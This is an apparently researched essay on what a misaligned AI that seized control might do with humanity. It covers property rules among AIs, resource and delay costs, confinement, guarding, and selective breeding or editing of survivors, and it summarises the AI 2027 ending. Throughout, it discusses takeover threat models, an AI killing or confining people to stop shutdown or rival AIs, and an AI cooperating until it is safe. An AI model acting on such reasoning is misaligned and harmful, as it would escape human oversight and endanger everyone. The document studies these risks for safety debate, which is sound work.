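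Observers might not consider the treatment of humans relevant. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you would not conclude that he was a thief. An alien AI might see humans much as we see the hen, especially if it had killed its own creators.

### Property rules among AIs

Guive thinks AIs would leave people alone for a different reason. If there are many AIs, they will need rules about who owns what. A group that seized everything people owned would weaken those rules, and every AI would have to wonder whether it was next. Guive compares this to Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it, and Alaska could not stop them. Guive thinks they don't, mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards. The same reasoning could protect people who lived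 on income from their property after their labour had become worthless.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want to give AIs the right to own property and make contracts. Their article *AI Rights for Human Safety* uses game theory to argue that under current law, humans and AIs each do best by disempowering or destroying the other, and that these rights would let them make small, repeated trades instead. Guive notes that this proposal depends on AIs wanting to buy human labour, while the argument from property rules does not.

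Property rules could protect billions of people and leave them freer than any other purpose on the list. But they protect only what people own, and many people own almost nothing. A person with no assets and no labour worth buying could starve even if everyone's property were secure. Such people would depend on relatives, charities or governments that still had wealth.

The AIs might also agree on rules that leave people out. Guive considers three possibilities: one dominant AI owns everything, only beings with superhuman skill at coordination can own things, or only AIs can. Yudkowsky and Soares think some such arrangement is very likely. Humans have kept property rules for thousands of years without extending them to hens. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* they imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and the final say on all big decisions. Nobody could predict when the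 humans there would take control, but it would be surprising if they never did.

Guive replies that differences in sophistication do not usually lead to robbery when both sides live under the same laws. Amazon is far better at coordination than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but he is still safe from it. The police also protect him, and people might have no such protection against a superintelligence. Guive expects AIs to enter the economy gradually, in organisations that mix them with people, so humans and AIs would not be obvious opposing sides. A powerful society is more likely to seize everything from another when the two meet suddenly and share no laws, as happened in Tasmania in the nineteenth century.

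AIs may have a further reason to be careful about where they draw the line. The most capable AI of one year could be outdated by the next, so a rule that the strong may take from the weak could soon threaten the AIs that adopted it. A rule that excluded only humans would avoid this, but the AIs would have to trust their successors not to change it.

None of this helps if a single AI can overpower everyone else. In January 2026, Guive put the chance of an explosive feedback loop in AI software at 5–10%, partly because the chip supply could not grow fast enough to keep up. Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible that one AI would come to dominate, but find it hard to say whether this would happen.

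### How the purposes compare

| Purpose | Living people needed? | How many | How free | How long | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour before full automation | Yes | Probably millions | Perhaps closely directed | Years or decades | Robots |
| Labour after full automation | Yes | Probably none | As output requires | While they cost less than robots | More robots |
| Backup maintenance | Yes | Perhaps thousands | Free enough to improvise | While one disaster could disable all machines | Shielded spares |
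| Unique information | No | A record of everyone | Irrelevant | Until the AI has scanned them | Stored data |
| Scientific study | Perhaps | Thousands to billions | Depends on the experiment | Until the AI has learned enough | Simulations |
| Option value | Perhaps not | A few thousand | Hardly matters | Until the AI has settled its plans | Frozen or scanned brains |
| Trade with aliens | Only for some buyers | None to everyone | Up to the buyer | Until a sale, or longer | Copies of records |
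| Showing trustworthiness | Yes | Nearly everyone | Visibly free | While strangers might appear | Faked evidence, mind inspection |
| Property rules | Yes | Everyone with enough property | As free as owners are now | While AIs need the rules | Rules for AIs only |

One group of people could serve several of these purposes at once. The same 4,000 could restart the machines after a disaster, take part in experiments and keep the AI's options open. The total would therefore be close to the largest number needed for any one purpose, and much less than the sum.

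Turchin adds up the small benefits of keeping people, subtracts the danger they pose and the value of their atoms and habitat, and concludes that any AI would want to keep some humans alive. Each extra reason makes it more likely that the AI keeps somebody, but it raises the number only if it requires a lot of people. Once machines can do all the work, most of the reasons that require a lot of people depend on somebody other than the AI, such as an alien buyer, a suspicious stranger or a society of other AIs.

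## Would people be confined even if keeping them free were cheap?

An AI with a reason to keep humans could leave them on Earth, move them into an enclosure, run them as software, or store a record of them and let them die. All of these would probably take a tiny share of the resources that a superintelligence could eventually reach, so saving resources would be a weak reason to confine people. But the AI would still need some reason to prefer free people to confined or stored ones, and it might want to confine them because they were dangerous.

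### The forms of preservation, from cheapest to dearest

The way to keep humans that takes the fewest resources is to store a record of them, such as a brain scan that the AI never runs. Even scans may be more than it needs. In the discussion under the LessWrong essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, the essayist suggests that a stingy superintelligence could keep only human genetic data and an archive of the internet. Later it could grow new humans and bring them up in a fake society of AIs pretending to be people. The species could then continue, even though everyone now alive would have died.

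Running the scans as uploads takes computing power as well as storage. Keeping bodies alive takes more resources, because people need air, food and a tolerable temperature. The AI could provide these in shelters or an orbital habitat while it wrecked the rest of the planet. Keeping Earth intact takes the most, because the AI would have to limit the heat and damage from its own industry and let enough sunlight reach the planet.

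In his September 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt roughly estimated the resources most of these would require, as fractions of everything the AIs would ultimately control.

| Form | What the AI has to do | Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stored records | Scan people and keep the data | None, but less than running uploads |
| Uploads | Scan people and run the software | About a trillionth, perhaps less |
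| Shelters or a habitat | House and feed everyone | Between uploads and an intact Earth |
| Intact Earth | Restrain its industry and spare the sunlight | Probably under a billionth |

These fractions are small, but the total is enormous. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach at about 4 billion. A billionth of that is four galaxies. If a typical galaxy has a hundred billion stars, a trillionth is still about 400 million stars.

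### Why delay costs more than matter

People would use far fewer than 400 million stars. Turchin estimates that keeping a person alive in space would take at least 10 tonnes of material, so 100 billion tonnes would house all of humanity. The Earth weighs 60 billion times as much, and Turchin counts it as about half of the easily accessible solid matter in the inner solar system.

Ten tonnes per person looks optimistic. Turchin compares it with the International Space Station, which he puts at 300 tonnes for six people, or 50 tonnes each, and its crew depend on deliveries from Earth. A permanent home with farms and thick radiation shielding might need far more. The table shows the same calculation for eight billion people, with a deliberately generous guess of 1,000 tonnes each.

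| Tonnes per person | Mass for eight billion people | Share of the inner solar system's solid matter | Mass for 4,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 billion tonnes | 1 part in 150 billion | 40,000 tonnes |
| 50 | 400 billion tonnes | 1 part in 30 billion | 200,000 tonnes |
| 1,000 | 8 trillion tonnes | 1 part in 1.5 billion | 4 million tonnes |

Turchin's conclusion holds even under the generous guess. An AI that kept 4,000 people instead of everyone would save less than a billionth of the solid matter in one part of one solar system. That is a weak reason to let billions die, but it could still be enough if a few thousand people supply nearly all of the benefit.

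The AI would lose more from delay than from giving up resources. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. An AI that sets out a month later will reach slightly fewer of them, however fast it travels. Greenblatt points out in the comments on the Redwood Research notes that giving people a whole star in the long run would take less than 10^(−20) of all galactic resources, which is negligible compared with what the AI would lose through a short delay at the start.

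Preserving people would delay the AI because the fastest way to expand is probably to build as much industry as possible on Earth, and the waste heat could make the planet uninhabitable. The AI would have to slow down, or wait until people were safely in shelters. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Sparing the Earth as well would delay it by less than three years, and probably by less than one.

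Even the material that people use matters mainly because diverting it delays the AI's growth. Suppose the AI's industry doubles every year and early on it gives up 1% of its equipment to build shelters. It regains that 1% in about five days, and from then on it stays about five days behind where it would have been.

Estimates of how much an AI would lose from a month's delay differ. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a December 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a guess that sparing the Earth from overheating would take about a month and lose the AI roughly one part in a trillion. Greenblatt's figure of about a billionth for a delay of up to three years implies a monthly loss at least 30 times as large. Both figures are tiny, and both assume an AI that does not mind waiting.

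### What a weak motive would buy

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky, who co-founded that research institute, argues that an AI would not give people something merely because it could easily spare it. Suppose that an AI surrounds the sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would reduce its energy income by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, would lose the same proportion by giving you $77. He would hardly notice the loss, but he still won't give you the money.

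The comparison works against anyone who thinks a low price is enough to get a request granted. But Arnault has a reason to refuse that an AI might not have, since billions of other people could ask him for the same thing. When a commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* raised the $77, its author replied similarly that there are too many good causes for any billionaire to fund them all, whereas humanity is a single, conspicuous case that the AI would have the resources to help.

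In his reply to Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano starts from the same small numbers. He expects that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. He therefore thinks that even a tiny preference in favor of humans could decide whether it does so, and he finds it hard to be confident that an AI would have no such preference. He and Greenblatt both think this preference could be enough for an AI to keep people alive, not just keep records of them.

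Whether an AI would leave people living on Earth depends on what it wants to preserve, as well as how strongly it wants to. Suppose leaving Earth intact takes one billionth of an AI's resources. An AI that would give up two billionths so that people can go on with their lives, and that sees no value in a stored record of them, would leave people on Earth. An AI that would give up five billionths to preserve the human species, but regards a stored record as just as good as a living population, would store the record and use the remaining resources for something else. It would keep nobody alive, even though its preference is stronger.

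An AI that values people only as a means has no reason to devote more resources to them than their use requires, even if keeping them free would take only a trillionth of what it has. This is the main difficulty for anyone who hopes that usefulness would keep people free. If the AI wants a human genome, it will store one. If it wants caretakers who can improvise after a disaster, it needs living people but not an intact Earth. It would spend resources on people's freedom only if that freedom was part of what it wanted from them, for example if it hoped to impress observers.

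People also disagree about whether a slight preference would lead an AI to provide even the forms that take few resources. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes compares the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and who buys peaches every time rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might slightly prefer a universe with people in it and still give them up for one more galaxy, because a galaxy would provide an enormous amount of whatever else it wants.

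Greenblatt answers that he means another sort of caring, in which the AI is willing to spend some small fraction of its resources on people however rich it becomes. Humans often behave like this. He suggests that even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His critics reply that this may be a quirk of human minds, and one calls it "absolutely bonkers" to expect it of a superintelligence. Greenblatt himself sees only about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about people, for people's own sake, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping them alive. He thinks it 75% likely that trade with others would give AIs enough incentive to do so, but only if they care about such trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

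### Shelters or storage

In another exchange under the Redwood Research notes, a commenter doubted Greenblatt's estimate that keeping people physically alive might take at most about a thousand times as many resources as uploading them. To the commenter, supporting bodies for generation after generation seemed to require vastly more resources than putting everyone "on ice" and reviving them if a buyer turned up.

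Greenblatt replied that the main burden on the AI is the initial delay rather than upkeep. To upload people, the AI has to find and scan them all before its industry kills them, and to shelter them, it has to find them all and move them indoors. The two delays are probably similar. After that, feeding people for a billion years takes almost none of the resources available in the cosmos.

The commenter then asked about the early choice between building at full speed on Earth and starting more slowly from the Moon and Mercury. Greenblatt thought the AI could mostly avoid that choice by expanding on Earth until it could build shelters, pausing while it moved people into them, and then resuming its expansion. This persuaded the commenter that the initial slowdown was what mattered, though they still considered the resulting loss of galaxies large in absolute terms.

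If Greenblatt is right, keeping living people instead of uploads would take few extra resources. But his plan also confines people. The AI puts them in shelters and takes the rest of the planet because that is faster than sparing the Earth. Leaving them free might delay the AI by another year or two.

The commenter also argued that an AI that wanted to sell humans to aliens would not know in advance what the buyers wanted. Some might want living people, but others might prefer an untouched copy from the present day to the descendants of people who had spent a million years in a shelter. Stored copies would suit most buyers, because the AI could revive the people later and rebuild their surroundings. It would lose only buyers who insisted on originals who had never stopped living.

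Greenblatt asked about buyers who wanted the AI not to do anything to people that those people considered as bad as death. Such a buyer would want people's wishes to count, and many people would refuse to be scanned. The commenter agreed that aliens might care about this, but thought their wishes were unlikely to match so exactly those of the humans now alive. It is also unclear what those humans would choose. Some might prefer a comfortable simulation to a bare shelter, while another commenter suspects that many religious people would rather die than be uploaded.

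The AI might also never run the copies it stores. One commenter argues that an upload that is never run is as good as dead, and Greenblatt agrees. But he adds that running some uploads would take so few resources that the AI would do it if it had any motive at all. An AI that kept uploads only to sell them later would have no such motive.

### Impatience and races

All of these losses are small only for a patient AI. Suppose it discounts the future by 1% a year, so that reaching its goals a year later makes them worth 1% less to it. A one-month delay would then lose it about 0.08% of the value of everything it hopes to achieve, or roughly 800 million times the trillionth in *Quick polls on AGI doom*. If the AI were willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people, it would accept a delay of about three seconds for them.

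In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt lists an AI's impatience as one of the main reasons a slight motive might not be enough. He adds that an impatient AI is less likely to take over, because it gains less from resources that arrive late and has more reason to accept a deal with humans now.

Impatience also makes a remnant more likely relative to the alternatives. Moving eight billion people into shelters could hold up construction for weeks, but an AI could probably move 4,000 in a day or two, or build around them. The time saved could be decisive for an AI in a hurry, provided that it had some use for living people and could not make do with stored cells. A patient AI would save only a trivial amount of matter by keeping so few.

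A race between AIs has a similar effect. Suppose two equal AIs are both doubling their industry every month and will eventually divide the available resources in proportion to their size. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up half as large as its rival, and its share falls from a half to a third. It therefore loses a sixth of all the resources, compared with a trillionth for the same delay when there was only one AI. If both paused together, neither would lose its share, so the danger comes from AIs that cannot make or enforce an agreement to pause.

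Christiano thinks conflict of this kind is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. In the exchange on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares replies that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because a single AI would probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. On this point, the outcome Soares expects is better for people than the one Christiano expects, since an AI with no rivals can wait.

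Turchin warns that the Earth is doomed if an AI wants to surround the sun with collectors as early as possible, because the planet contains so much of the material within easy reach. He thinks even a benevolent AI might be in a hurry. But lifting material out of the Earth's gravity takes a lot of energy, so mining asteroids could be more efficient.

### Guarding people

An AI might confine people for security even if it had space, matter and time to spare. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI would have a reason to kill everyone, because people might build a rival AI and try to get round any monitoring. An AI that had some use for people could apply the same argument when choosing between keeping many people and keeping few.

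Beyman thinks people would never stop plotting to regain control. He thinks a planet is a good place to plot because human rebels need only water, food and shelter, while machines depend on long supply chains. A few thousand people in a space habitat would have no mines or chip factories.

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, replied to Soares that several superintelligent police for every human would use little energy, and that they could also run the habitat and maintain its equipment. Suppose he is far too optimistic about the energy, and guarding one person takes 10 kilowatts, about a hundred times what a human body uses. Guarding eight billion people would then take about one part in five trillion of the sun's output. Letting sunlight through to the Earth would mean giving up about two thousand times as much energy.

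Christiano makes the same point about powerful AIs in general. He thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. But the safeguards would have to work for a very long time, because a risk of one in a billion each year becomes a near certainty over the five billion years or so that the sun has left. The AI's lead would presumably grow in the meantime, though, so a rival that humans built in a million years would pose very little danger to it.

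The security argument is much stronger for a young AI. Before it has its own factories and robots, people might still be able to switch it off, and it could not yet guard billions of them. Christiano accepts that a weak AI might find it hard to make itself safe without killing people. Turchin disagrees because he thinks an attempt at mass killing would provoke resistance and make a shutdown more likely, so the AI should cooperate until no human weapon can hurt it. Commenters on Soares's essay suggest that the AI could take less drastic precautions, such as confiscating advanced computer chips or destroying human technology, although most people would starve if that included the technology that feeds them.

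An AI would have the strongest security reason to reduce the population when it was least able to build a comfortable enclosure. By the time it could house everyone in orbit, it could also guard them where they were, which would probably take fewer resources than moving eight billion people. If an AI that powerful did move people into a habitat, it would more likely be because it wanted the Earth than for security.

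People under guard might already be confined, even if they could live anywhere on Earth. They could not build certain machines, and the guards would have to control every computer that could run a dangerous program. They probably could not leave for another star unless the guards went with them. If they could not leave, the whole Earth would fit the definition of a reserve.

Soares and Shulman disagreed about how severe the limits would be. Soares described a humanity confined to the solar system and "shackled forever to a low tech level", an outcome he thought unlikely because he expected people to die. Shulman replied that survivors would have a small share of the resources, but that confinement and low technology were unnecessary because the AI could avoid both using few of its resources. He seems right that avoiding them would take little, since guards clever enough to recognise a dangerous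 project could allow all the others, including most advanced technology and escorted travel.

People already live under some restrictions of this kind. They may not enrich uranium at home, for example, and few would call that imprisonment. But citizens can sometimes change their laws or replace the people who enforce them. Under the AI's guards they could do neither, and they would have only as much freedom as the AI chose to leave them. An AI that guarded people purely to protect itself would have no reason to forbid harmless things, but it might still forbid some because it would have no reason to take much trouble telling them from dangerous ones.

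### How likely is mass death with survivors?

A few people have estimated how many humans would survive if misaligned AIs took over. These estimates are personal judgements, unsupported by data or a tested model. Most of the relevant ones are Greenblatt's, and he has changed them several times. He describes his own notes as low-effort.

| Greenblatt's estimate | Causes of death counted | Chance of mass death | Chance of extinction |
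|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on Soares's essay | All | 50% that over 99% die | 33% |
| Later edit to that comment | All | 40% that over half die, 20% that over 99% die | Not given |
| Notes of September 2025 | Industrial expansion | 25% that a high fraction die | 15% |
| Later comment on the notes | Industrial expansion | 35% that over half die | 25% |

The Redwood Research notes estimate a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The 10% difference is the chance that it kills a large share but leaves some people alive. The later comment raises both figures by ten points, so the difference stays the same. When deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to kill people are included, the notes estimate a 25% chance of extinction overall and an expected death toll of about half of humanity.

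The 10% covers outcomes that would leave more than two billion survivors on average, so it is not an estimate of the chance of a small remnant. Greenblatt says these outcomes add about 7 percentage points to the expected share of people killed, which means that about 70% of people die in them on average. Some could leave only a few thousand people alive, but others would then have to leave far more than two billion. Some survivors might also be software, since Greenblatt doesn't count people as dead if they consent to being uploaded or would accept it on reflection.

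There is some reason to doubt these middling outcomes, in which billions die and billions survive. People who could see that the oceans were about to boil would fight back as hard as they could, and they might stop the AI or give it a reason to kill the rest of them. For a middling outcome to happen, the AI would have to be strong enough to ignore the resistance and care enough to save some people, but not care enough to wait until it could save nearly all of them.

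Other estimates are even less specific. *Quick polls on AGI doom* reports a median estimate of 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life, but only 12 people answered, and the question was not conditional on a takeover and did not distinguish extinction from survival.

Greenblatt's first comment, on *But why would the AI kill us?*, comes closest to an estimate for a remnant. It implies about a 17% chance that more than 99% of people die but some survive. A later edit cut the chance of more than 99% dying from 50% to 20%. If a third of those cases still left survivors, which Greenblatt does not say, the 17% would fall to about 7%. Both figures cover any number of survivors up to about 80 million, whether or not they are free.

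## Would the people kept be altered to suit their use?

Even if we knew how many people would survive a takeover, we would not know what their descendants would be like after a few centuries in an AI's care. The AI might change them deliberately, by choosing who had children or by editing their genes. They might also change without anyone intending it, because the people best suited to captivity would tend to have the most children. Biologists have measured both kinds of change in animals.

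### Breeding for a purpose

Broilers, the chickens that farmers raise for meat, are a well-measured case of deliberate change. Breeders pick the birds with the most of some trait, such as weight, and breed only from those. The standard formula for the improvement in one generation is

*R* = *h*²*S*,

where *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the flock's average and *h*² is the heritability, the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genes parents pass on. If the parents are 100 grams heavier than average and the heritability is 0.4, the next generation will be about 40 grams heavier. The breeders then start again from the heavier flock.

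Researchers at the University of Alberta measured the cumulative effect of selective breeding by raising three kinds of chicken on the same modern feed. Two came from flocks that nobody had bred selectively since 1957 and 1978, and the third was a commercial breed from 2005. After 56 days the birds averaged 905, 1,808 and 4,202 grams. The 2005 birds also needed a third as much feed as the 1957 birds for each gram of breast meat.

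Breeding birds to be heavy and efficient also led to more skeletal defects and metabolic disorders, among other changes. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* explains that bigger muscles need more blood, and that in susceptible birds the vessels of the lungs may not carry enough, which overloads the heart. The review cautions that fast growth does not inevitably lead to heart failure. But a farmer who cares only about income has a reason to correct such a problem only when it costs more than the extra meat is worth.

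People would be much harder to change by breeding than chickens. A hen can have 120 chicks a year and a cock nearly 1,000, so breeders can use only the very best. Cattle have improved more slowly because a cow may have only one calf a year. If a generation of chickens takes about a year, the change from 1957 to 2005 took 48 generations. The same number of human generations would take 1,200 years or more, with far fewer children to choose from.

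The slowness of human breeding matters for labour, the purpose that most resembles farming. If an AI needed human workers for only ten or twenty years, until it had enough robots, it would have no time to breed better workers and would have to rely on training, drugs or persuasion. But slow breeding would not protect people from an AI that could edit embryos or rewrite an upload directly.

### Change that nobody plans

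Steelhead are trout that grow up in rivers, migrate to the sea and return to spawn. Some hatcheries raise and release young steelhead to rebuild wild populations, so their managers want fish that do well in a river. In 2007, Araki, Cooper and Blouin tested whether a hatchery on the Hood River in Oregon was producing such fish.

*On the reproductive success of early-generation hatchery fish in the wild* (Christie, Ford and Blouin, 2014) describes an experiment in which a hatchery bred some fish from two wild parents and others from one wild and one hatchery-raised parent. Over five years, the hatchery raised both groups together and released them. When the fish returned from the sea and spawned in the river, researchers used genetic tests to match the next generation to its parents. The fish with one hatchery-raised parent had only 55–60% as many offspring as the fish with two wild parents.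 Because both groups had grown up in the same conditions, the difference was probably inherited.

A later study led by Araki followed the river's fish for another generation. Fish born in the wild to two hatchery parents had 37% of the reproductive success of fish whose parents were both wild, although neither group had ever been in a hatchery.

The effect may not be general. Christie and colleagues report that similar comparisons in Chinook and coho salmon found no significant difference between fish with more and less hatchery ancestry. *Broodstock History Strongly Influences Natural Spawning Success in Hatchery Steelhead* (Ford, Murdoch and colleagues, 2016) then found a large difference in steelhead from another river. Fish with two hatchery parents had less than 20% of the spawning success of naturally born fish, while hatchery females with two naturally born parents did at least as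 well as naturally born females. However, the hatchery programme raised and released the two hatchery groups partly in different places, which could explain some of the gap.

When the Hood River hatchery used hatchery steelhead as parents, they produced almost twice as many returning offspring as wild fish did. *Offspring of first-generation hatchery steelhead trout* therefore treats adaptation to captivity as a sufficient explanation, without assuming a general genetic decline. In an Oregon State University news release, Blouin called fish from traditional hatcheries "a fish version of white lab mice".

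*Genetic adaptation to captivity in species conservation programs* (Frankham, 2007) reviews the same pattern in other species. After 25 generations in captivity, a population of wild rats started breeding much earlier, had almost three times as many litters and was more docile, and the share of sterile females fell from 35% to zero. Such changes come mainly from genetic variants that were rare and harmful in the wild but help in captivity, and that become harmful again when the animals return to the wild.

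People would probably adapt to captivity much more slowly. Twenty-five human generations take more than 600 years, and selection would be weaker because nearly every child in a well-supplied reserve would survive. The vast majority of salmon leave no surviving offspring, so a trait that helps a little in the hatchery can spread quickly. Frankham adds that adaptation depends on the effective population size. Chance has more influence in a small group and selection has less, so a few thousand people should adapt somewhat less than a few billion would, although they would lose genetic variation faster.

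The captive rats may not have been worse off than their wild ancestors. Adaptation to captivity mostly harms animals when they have to live outside again. In one survey that Frankham cites, 38% of releases of captive-bred animals succeeded, compared with 75% for animals caught in the wild, though genetic adaptation is only one possible reason for the difference. Similarly, after thousands of years, people might be unable to live without their keeper. An AI that wanted them to stay would have no reason to prevent this.

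An AI that wanted to prevent this would have to make an effort. A hatchery for the delta smelt, an endangered Californian fish, tries to, but *Loss of plasticity in maturation timing after ten years of captive spawning* reports that its fish became less flexible about when they mature. The best remedy is fewer generations in captivity, which conservationists can seldom arrange. Frankham also found that giving every parent the same number of offspring, which slows the loss of genetic variation, also slows adaptation to captivity but doesn't reduce the harm when animals are released. An AI could do better than a hatchery by growing each new generation from embryos frozen at the start.

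### People edited to please their keeper

An AI might also alter people because it liked them better that way. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that preserves humanity in a version it has "edited to be more palatable to it". This follows from their view that an AI's other preferences would distort any wish to preserve people. People are similarly selective about conserving animals, campaigning for pandas but letting the giant earwig die out.

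The editing could be gradual. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, an AI lets humanity grow and change but keeps nudging the process towards its own odd preferences. Perhaps nobody living through this would notice anything wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that their examples are illustrations, not predictions.

This argument is about an AI that cares about people in some distorted way, so it is more of a problem for those who hope an AI will care slightly about people than for those who hope it will find them useful. The way humans conserve other species also supports the argument only partly, because a wish to preserve something can include a wish not to improve it. The people who run the smelt hatchery, for example, want smelt like the wild ones, not tamer or prettier ones.

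*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) describes a more extreme version. It is fiction written as a forecast, with the stated goal of "predictive accuracy", and it has two endings. In the "race" ending, a misaligned AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. A few years later, laboratories and data centres cover the Earth, and "bioengineered human-like creatures" sit in something like offices all day, watching readouts and "excitedly approving of everything". The scenario likens the difference between these creatures and humans to that between corgis and wolves.

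The AI engineered these creatures as replacements for humans. It did not breed them from captive people, as the corgi comparison might suggest, and a few years would be far too short for that. The people who died survive only as genomes and brain scans, which the AI stores "for future study or revival". So the ending does not describe an altered remnant, though the motive for making the creatures could also apply to one. The creatures exist because their approval satisfies some of the AI's drives, and earlier in the story training has given its predecessors a strong bias towards whatever looks good to their human overseers. Real people would be a poor source of approval because they sometimes disapprove.

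*AI 2027* gives a clear example of a use that altered people would serve better than unaltered ones, but it doesn't establish how likely this outcome is. It describes itself as one of many possible futures and warns that uncertainty increases substantially after 2026. In its other ending, humans remain in control.

The AI might also alter people if it kept them to show strangers that it can be trusted, since making people always seem content could be easier than giving them good lives. Strangers who could examine brains would notice if people were only pretending, but they might not notice if people had become unable to feel discontent, unless they compared them with genomes or records from before the takeover, which the AI would supply.

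### Would being useless protect people?

Vladimir Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people would be safer from this sort of treatment if the AI had no use for them. Factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of the processes that extract value from them. A technologically mature AI would have nothing to extract from people, so it would have no practical reason to make their lives worse. If it cared about them even slightly, it could give them a good life within the small share of resources it allowed them.

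An AI would alter the people it kept if its gain from the change outweighed the value it placed on leaving them as they would wish to be. When people are useful, that gain can be large, as it is for a farmer whose hens could lay more eggs. Nesov argues that the AI gains nothing from altering useless people, so placing even a slight value on leaving them as they wish is enough to protect them. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the AI does gain something if it has its own tastes about what people should be like, and that it probably wouldn't place any value on leaving them as they wish, because an AI could care about humans without caring about what they wish.

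Nesov gives some reason to expect the right sort of care, since language models learn from human writing and most humans would not want an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out or suffer if they could easily and safely prevent it. He guesses a 20% chance of extinction and only about a 1% chance that humanity's future is warped in ways that people would reject on reflection. The second number seems low given how little anyone knows about what a slightly caring AI would care about.

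He also considers a security motive. An AI could make people harmless by making them docile, as captivity did to the rats. But it could also do this by denying them direct access to the physical world, perhaps by running them as software, which Nesov says would not require any sinister changes to their minds. Since a powerful AI could guard people with very little effort, safety seems a weak reason to alter them.

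Usefulness gives an AI that doesn't care about people a reason both to keep some of them alive and to change them. The argument doesn't make uselessness good for people in general, because if *f* is zero as well, the AI has no reason to alter people or to keep them.

One of Nesov's commenters doubts that an AI that cared slightly about people would give them what they wanted. The very rich do sometimes preserve things for little practical benefit, as when Jeff Bezos had rocket engines from Apollo 11 raised from the seabed and gave them to the Smithsonian. But the thing preserved has no say, and humanity might end up with storage space for its brain scans.

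### Which uses reward leaving people alone

Some of an AI's possible uses for people depend on the people being unaltered, just as a museum would have little use for an Apollo engine that somebody had improved.

The University of Alberta, for example, has kept its 1957 strain of chickens without selective breeding so that researchers can compare modern birds with it, and scientists have used a related flock in more than 100 papers. It seems to have changed very little. One estimate puts the adult weight of its birds at 2.37 kilograms, against 2.38 kilograms in 1959. Breeding these chickens to grow faster would make them useless as a benchmark, even though they would be more valuable to a farmer.

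An AI that kept people to study how evolved minds work, or as a living record of its own origins, would have the same reason to leave them as they are. So would an AI that kept people in case they became useful later, since it could not know which of their traits it would need.

| Purpose | Changes that would help the AI | What it would need to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | More output, less upkeep | Only the skills for the job |
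| Backup maintenance | Loyalty, tolerance of boredom | Judgement and initiative |
| Supplying approval | Constant enthusiasm | Some resemblance to people |
| Showing trustworthiness | Looking content | Whatever observers can check |
| Trade with aliens | Whatever the buyer prefers | Whatever the buyer can check |
| Scientific baseline or historical record | None | As much as possible |
| Option value | Almost none | As much variety as possible |

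An AI could pursue several of these purposes with separate groups. People do this with chickens. Universities keep small control flocks because a benchmark needs only a few hundred birds, while farms keep billions of altered birds because each extra one provides more meat. If AIs treated people similarly, the uses that required the most people would often be those for which altering them was useful, so few people would be left unaltered. The main exception is keeping people to show observers who are hard to fool that the AI is trustworthy, which could require nearly everyone to survive with their minds intact.

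Keeping people unaltered could also be oppressive. Human societies change by themselves, so an AI that wanted a faithful record of the 2020s would have to stop its people from changing. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an AI that governs humanity by the values of that decade for tens of thousands of years, however badly those values come to fit. It would be like requiring people today to live under eleventh-century law.

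## How much of what people value would be lost?

An AI that took control might let eight billion people go on living on Earth, but keep the final say and never let them settle anywhere else. It might instead keep 5,000 people in a reserve and never let their number grow. Or everyone might die, with the AI keeping only brain scans, genomes and an archive of the internet. The table compares these outcomes with an extinction that leaves neither people nor records.

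| | Extinction | Stored records only | 5,000 in a reserve | 8 billion on Earth under AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present lives | All lost | All lost, unless revival counts as survival | All but 5,000 lost | Kept |
| Future lives | None | None, unless the AI creates them | About 60 births a year | About 100 million births a year |
| Self-government | Gone | Gone | Local at most | Local at most |
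| Cultural variety | Gone | Recorded, but nobody lives it | Mostly gone | Mostly kept, at least at first |
| Chance to grow | Gone | Gone, unless the AI revives people | Gone | Gone beyond Earth |

The birth figures assume stable populations whose members live for about 80 years.

### Lives, self-government and culture

Whether stored records would save anyone depends on what it takes for a person to survive. In the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, one commenter thinks a superintelligence could work out a person's mind from the positions of atoms in a frozen brain. Another replies that the rebuilt person would be more like a twin who had split off late in life. The second commenter wants to preserve their own first-person experience and doubts that a copy would continue it.

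In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a person's survival consists in links such as memory, intention and character, with no further fact behind them. These links give people a reason to care about their own futures, though perhaps a weaker one than a further fact would. Someone who agrees could think that being revived from a record is almost as good as staying alive.

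Self-government is at risk even if everyone lives. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), the philosopher Toby Ord observes that humanity controls its own fate, while chimpanzees and blackbirds do not. Under AI rule, people would be in the chimpanzees' position. Nesov thinks this need not mean coercion. The laws of physics constrain everything people do without coercing them, and an AI could similarly set limits and let people choose within them. But the laws of physics stay the same, whereas an AI could tighten its rules at any time.

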